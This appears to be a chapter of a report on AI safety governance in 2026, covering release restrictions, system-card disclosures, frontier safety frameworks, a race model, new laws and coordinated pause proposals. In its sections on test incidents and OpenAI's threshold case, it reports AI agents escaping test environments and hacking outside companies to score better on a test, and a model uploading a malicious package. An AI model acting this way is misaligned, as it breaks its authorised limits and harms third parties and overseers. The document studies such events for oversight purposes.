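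OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was ready at about the same time. The company had been showing it to officials for a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government asked OpenAI to limit the release, and on 26 June the company opened the model to only about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI complied but said this shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from users, including the people who defend networks. Altman told staff much the same in a memo, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

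It isn't clear who made the decision. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and an executive order that month had set up only a voluntary scheme for showing the government new models up to 30 days early. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that when the limits ended in July, a White House official disputed that there had been a "green light", saying OpenAI didn't need permission.

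The government's safeguard worked twice in a month. But unlike the FDA's vaccine guidance, it had no published standard, so neither company could know beforehand what evidence would be enough. The same administration had told the Pentagon in January that speed wins. Officials who can delay a model without explanation can do so for good or bad reasons, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

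### What the system cards admit

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long, and its most useful parts describe what went wrong. Late in its evaluation, the company found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and trust its monitoring too much. It was "not confident" that it had found all such problems. The 24-hour review had cleared the model for internal use, yet Anthropic later described troubling actions by early internal versions.

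Anthropic ran its slowest tests on biological weapons, in which experts questioned the model and volunteers used it to plan experiments, on an earlier version. It defended this by saying that the two versions had scored similarly on automated tests. That argument is reasonable but limited, because the experts were looking for things that automated tests miss. The model also got nearly full marks on many of the precise tests, so the company relied more on staff opinions and on trends.

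Critics have also used the cards against the company. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argued that Anthropic had missed a deadline in its own policy. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss the new risks when it deploys a much more capable model, so the argument depends on when deployment began. Google's argument similarly depended on the word "experimental".

In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier ones. The company largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions in its own Claude app. Other companies that build products on the model write their own instructions, so the fix may not reach their users. Anthropic knew about the problem before launch and released the model with a partial fix, favoring speed when its two goals conflicted. Outsiders would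 not have known about this decision if the company hadn't reported it.

### Tests that reached real systems

A model can do damage during testing as well as after release. Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

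An engineer can routinely check before each run that a test machine can't reach the internet. Several companies failed to ensure this, which suggests that they were checking the models more carefully than the test equipment. The incidents undermine the assumption that more testing before release is always safer, since a test of a dangerous ability can itself cause harm. They don't show that haste was the cause, because careful laboratories also make configuration mistakes and none of these disclosures measured the testers' workload.

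### People who left

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Coxon and Hubinger disagreed mainly about whether someone who believes AI could cause extinction should keep working at Anthropic.

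By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). Robinson's complaint deserves particular weight because the job gave a close view of what went into the reports, but calling the culture broken doesn't identify a specific launch that should have been delayed.

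Departures and leaks tend to make conflict look worse than it is, because testers who get the extra time they wanted rarely contact the press, while people who resign in protest have to explain why. But fear can also hide conflict. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the shares of former staff who criticized it. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and that the company had never used it, but people deciding whether to speak couldn't have counted on that. Company reports tend to understate conflict, since a company chooses which of its mistakes to describe and when.

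On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. This would put pressure on the companies if enough people left and were hard to replace, but it would also remove the people most likely to object to a launch. Kahn's sources thought the superalignment team had failed to get the chips it sought partly because Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for them, was no longer there.

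## Published safety thresholds, rival companies and new laws

Before GPT-4o's tests began, OpenAI's executives had agreed to launch an older version if the results were alarming. Under a frontier safety framework, a company plans ahead in this way for every future model. It publishes a list of dangerous abilities, tests each new model for them, and commits in advance to the safeguards the model will need.

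Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with such policies, eight of which set conditions for halting development.

### How a threshold is supposed to work

In the drone example, the army might write in January that any update able to fire without an operator needs four rounds of tests and a remote off switch. When an update arrives in June, the commander can't argue that it is a special case. The only remaining questions are whether it can fire without an operator and whether the tests and the switch are good enough.

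OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a few model abilities that could lead to such harm, including helping to make biological weapons, and sets two thresholds for each. A model is "High" if it makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it opens new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

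This settles part of the conflict early, when no launch date is at stake. The rest depends on judgment, because the framework doesn't give a number for "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the current version is clearer than the old one but not much of a commitment, since it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

### Who judges, and who can overrule

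| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Described in regular risk reports | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels, with lower "tracked" levels since April 2026 |
| Who reviews the evidence | Company specialists, with outside reviewers for some reports | Safety Advisory Group | Company staff, who write a safety case |
| Who decides | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body |
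| Who can overrule | The board | A board committee | No outsider |
| If a rival moves first | Anthropic may carry on | OpenAI may lower its requirements, on conditions | Google has linked its own adoption to that of others |

The entries for Anthropic and Google describe the latest versions of their policies, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, Google cannot release a model broadly until the internal body has approved its safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a given use. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the lower thresholds but called the new governance section thin, with little accountability to outsiders.

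None of the three companies gives an outsider a veto. Whoever makes the judgment always works for the company, as the Pentagon's testers work for the defense secretary, but has no law protecting their job.

In its February 2025 version, Google said that its adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore reserved some right to take their rivals' precautions into account when setting their own.

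### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

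The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves little if a rival's product already poses the same danger. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from a rival's chatbot, withholding them from OpenAI's users mostly sends those users to the rival.

But every company that follows a rival can make this argument, and OpenAI alone judges whether its conditions are met. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, and that it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. Dropping the "medium" limit is a smaller change than it sounds, because the old score measured the risk left after safeguards, while the new one measures the model's ability before them.

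OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. Since the clause requires a public announcement, its use should be easy to spot.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. A footnote in a later version allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic said so and pressed the US government to regulate.

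On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has an appendix on competitors. Time magazine reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders think both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In return, the company commits to publishing regular risk reports, some with outside review.

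Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Critics replied that the commitment to pause was meant for exactly those times when competition made pausing difficult. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the change, recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described outsiders who concluded that such commitments from any lab were worthless.

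That conclusion goes too far, because companies kept other parts of their frameworks. But the revision shows that a written tie-break rule lasts only as long as the people it binds want to keep it. As far as the public knows, Anthropic never had to follow its rule before dropping it.

### Models that crossed a threshold

Anthropic applied its third safety level for the first time in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. To meet that level's requirements, it released the model with filters that block such help and with stronger protection against theft of the model. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the level's security requirements so that it no longer had to protect against some kinds of theft by insiders.

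OpenAI had a similar case in biology. In June 2025 it warned that its next models might reach a High rating, and that summer it released one with the matching safeguards. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites the biology warning as a precedent for this harder case.

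It already had reason to worry. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then did several things that cost it time and money:

- It paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy.
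- It put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.
- It moved Astra's training and testing into more isolated systems and left many jobs stopped until they met the new standard.
- It extended its monitoring, at a cost of roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

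OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful hacking, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these would also block some legitimate defensive work.

Of the published cases, this one comes closest to a company keeping to its safety threshold. OpenAI slowed a model it badly wanted to sell while competing with rivals, and changed what customers got.

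The framework may not deserve the credit for the pauses. The first ones followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have ordered them after such an embarrassment even without a framework. OpenAI also believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but its policy was built around release and had left some internal tests without them.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, a month earlier. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). By 18 August the company was rewriting its safety framework, and the changes announced so far add safeguards (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two, had said on 14 August that it didn't need to pause if it followed the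 safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple mathematical model to give the standard explanation of why a rival's behavior would change how careful a company wants to be.

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a number drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

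A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams can see each other's capability, the leader sets its safety at

s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead in capability, and *s* stops rising at 1. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.75, the other team has 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.25, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5.

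The trailing team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.25, but winning that way would be worth only about 0.25 to it. Losing is also worth 0.25, because the leader's AI has a 0.5 chance of being safe and the loser values that outcome at 0.5. So the trailing team has no reason to overtake. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the trailing team could have won with a level of almost 0.35, which beats the 0.30 it would get from losing. The leader is as careful as it can be without giving its rival a reason to overtake, which leaves an even chance of disaster.

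| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| Average when μ is 1 | 42% | 67% |

Close races are more dangerous. Adding teams makes races closer, and with five teams and an enmity of 1 the average risk rises to 83 percent. Races are less close when skill matters more. If μ is 4, differences in ability matter more than corner-cutting, and the average risk for two teams with an enmity of 1 falls to 23 percent.

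Surprisingly, if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 is 50 percent instead of 67. At an enmity of 0.5 it is zero. Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is slightly behind can tell exactly how much safety to sacrifice to catch up.

### What the model implies for a company that stops

Anthropic defended its revision on the ground that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. In this model, it often wouldn't.

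With the same two teams, if the leader refuses to go below complete safety, the other team must lower its safety level to just under 0.75 to win. It has no reason to go lower, since a disaster would hurt it too. The chance of disaster is then about 25 percent, half of what it was when the leader cut corners to stay ahead. The leader still prefers to cut corners, because it values its own victory at 0.5 and, out of enmity, the rival's safer one at only 0.375.

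Anthropic's argument holds if a rival doesn't believe in the danger and would skip precautions whether or not anyone was ahead. In that case, a pause by the leader lets the least careful team win the race. Whether a pause helps therefore depends on what rivals believe, and a company about to lose business has a motive to assume that they dismiss the danger.

The model has only one race, one prize and one decision per team, and it leaves out regulators and agreements between teams. It assumes that any added safety slows a team down, although an AI that follows instructions is also easier to sell. It also assumes that a disaster harms winner and loser equally, so a company that could profit from an AI system while outsiders bore the harm would take more risks than the formula predicts.

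Later work changes some of the conclusions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, found that information can help as well as hurt, because teams that learn they are far apart can stop cutting corners. The Anh Han and colleagues modeled a race with many steps in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). They found that rules against skipping safety matter most when somebody could win soon, and that strict rules in a long race may do harm by holding back useful innovation.

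### Laws that reach every rival

Unlike a company's own safety framework, a law can slow all the competitors together. The laws passed so far mostly require companies to write a framework and follow it.

| | What a company must do | What it still decides | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Where its thresholds lie and whether to release | In force since January 2026; up to $1 million per violation |
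| New York, RAISE Act | Register, publish a framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | The same | From 1 January 2027; up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The same, subject to the audit | From the start of 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Write a framework, judge the risks before release, report to the EU's AI Office | Whether to sign, and how much risk is acceptable | Fines possible since August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide revenue |

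State laws place the heavier duties on developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the details of New York's law, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives those of the Illinois audits.

The one strong provision in California's law makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own published framework. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change. If the law had been in force in May 2025, Anthropic would have had to justify its late change to the security standard. In February 2026, the law didn't stop the company from dropping its promise to pause, because developers are bound only by the current version of their framework. Since those promises are legally binding,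 a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to make fewer of them.

OpenAI has split its promises between two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets California's law and the European code. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. The split could be purely administrative, but it could also make it harder to hold the company legally to the stricter document.

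In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had released a coding model rated High in cybersecurity without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. California's attorney general, who alone can enforce that part of the law, does not appear to have announced a penalty by early December. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue earns enough to cover a $1 million fine in under an hour, so the law deters mostly through publicity.

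New York's legislature had gone further in 2025. Its original bill would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have put responsibility ahead of speed when the two conflicted, with a court as the final judge. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's.

Illinois adds an outside auditor, who can check whether the company ran the tests it described and whether the people named as judges saw the results. The public now relies on employees and journalists to reveal this. But if auditors measure each company against its own framework, a company that sets low standards and meets them will pass.

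The European code comes closest to a rule about release. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to decide, before selling a model, whether its risks are acceptable, and not to go ahead if they aren't. They must also send regulators a report on the model and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. Each company still sets the level of risk it will accept. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act still binds developers who don't sign, and they must show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The European Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026, and no fines appear to have become public since.

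### Asking to slow down together

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call for a mechanism to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Within days, OpenAI called for an international body that could slow development when needed, Gizmodo reported. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, made a broader proposal for mandatory tests and legal power to stop a release, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

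In late July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) described it as a request for the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", the same problem the race model describes.

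On 12 September, Amodei (2026) turned the request into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and that the Hugging Face break-in suggested a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. Under the plan, each company first gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally.

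Safety frameworks don't show rivals whether other companies follow them. Because moving first matters most in a race, a company that expects others to cheat has a reason to cheat first. Lawfare quoted Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner".

By November OpenAI had let in evaluators too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company also offered to publish a measure of how well its models predict text, to help rivals agree on common thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The race model gives a reason to be careful about publishing this measure, because evidence that a rival is keeping its safety promises should calm a race, but evidence that the rival is only slightly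 ahead may intensify it.

Some critics doubt the motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown tends to keep the leading company ahead. That is a fair reason not to let Amodei set the pace, but it doesn't show that the current pace is safe.

### The antitrust suit

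US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a deal to improve products more slowly appears to be such an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies talk about safety. Sam Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for chatbot subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal deal when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the same day, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to private rivals deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking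 Congress for rules, as Huamani (2026) explained in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Courts don't infer one merely because competitors act alike, and the companies' public request for legal permission suggests that they had agreed on little at that point. If there was an agreement, safety would be a poor defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as a way to prevent dangerously cheap work. The Supreme Court ruled that a profession can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

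Antitrust law lets each company slow down on its own, though the race discourages it, but makes it risky for companies to slow down together. An antitrust exemption could remove that risk, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for one a ruse. A statute would also avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another.

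President Trump has rejected calls for such regulation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI companies joined him on 29 September in signing a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

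On 30 November Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new model to build the next one, even if its rivals did not. It also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would set a "speed limit" on using new models in this way. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, noted that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too.
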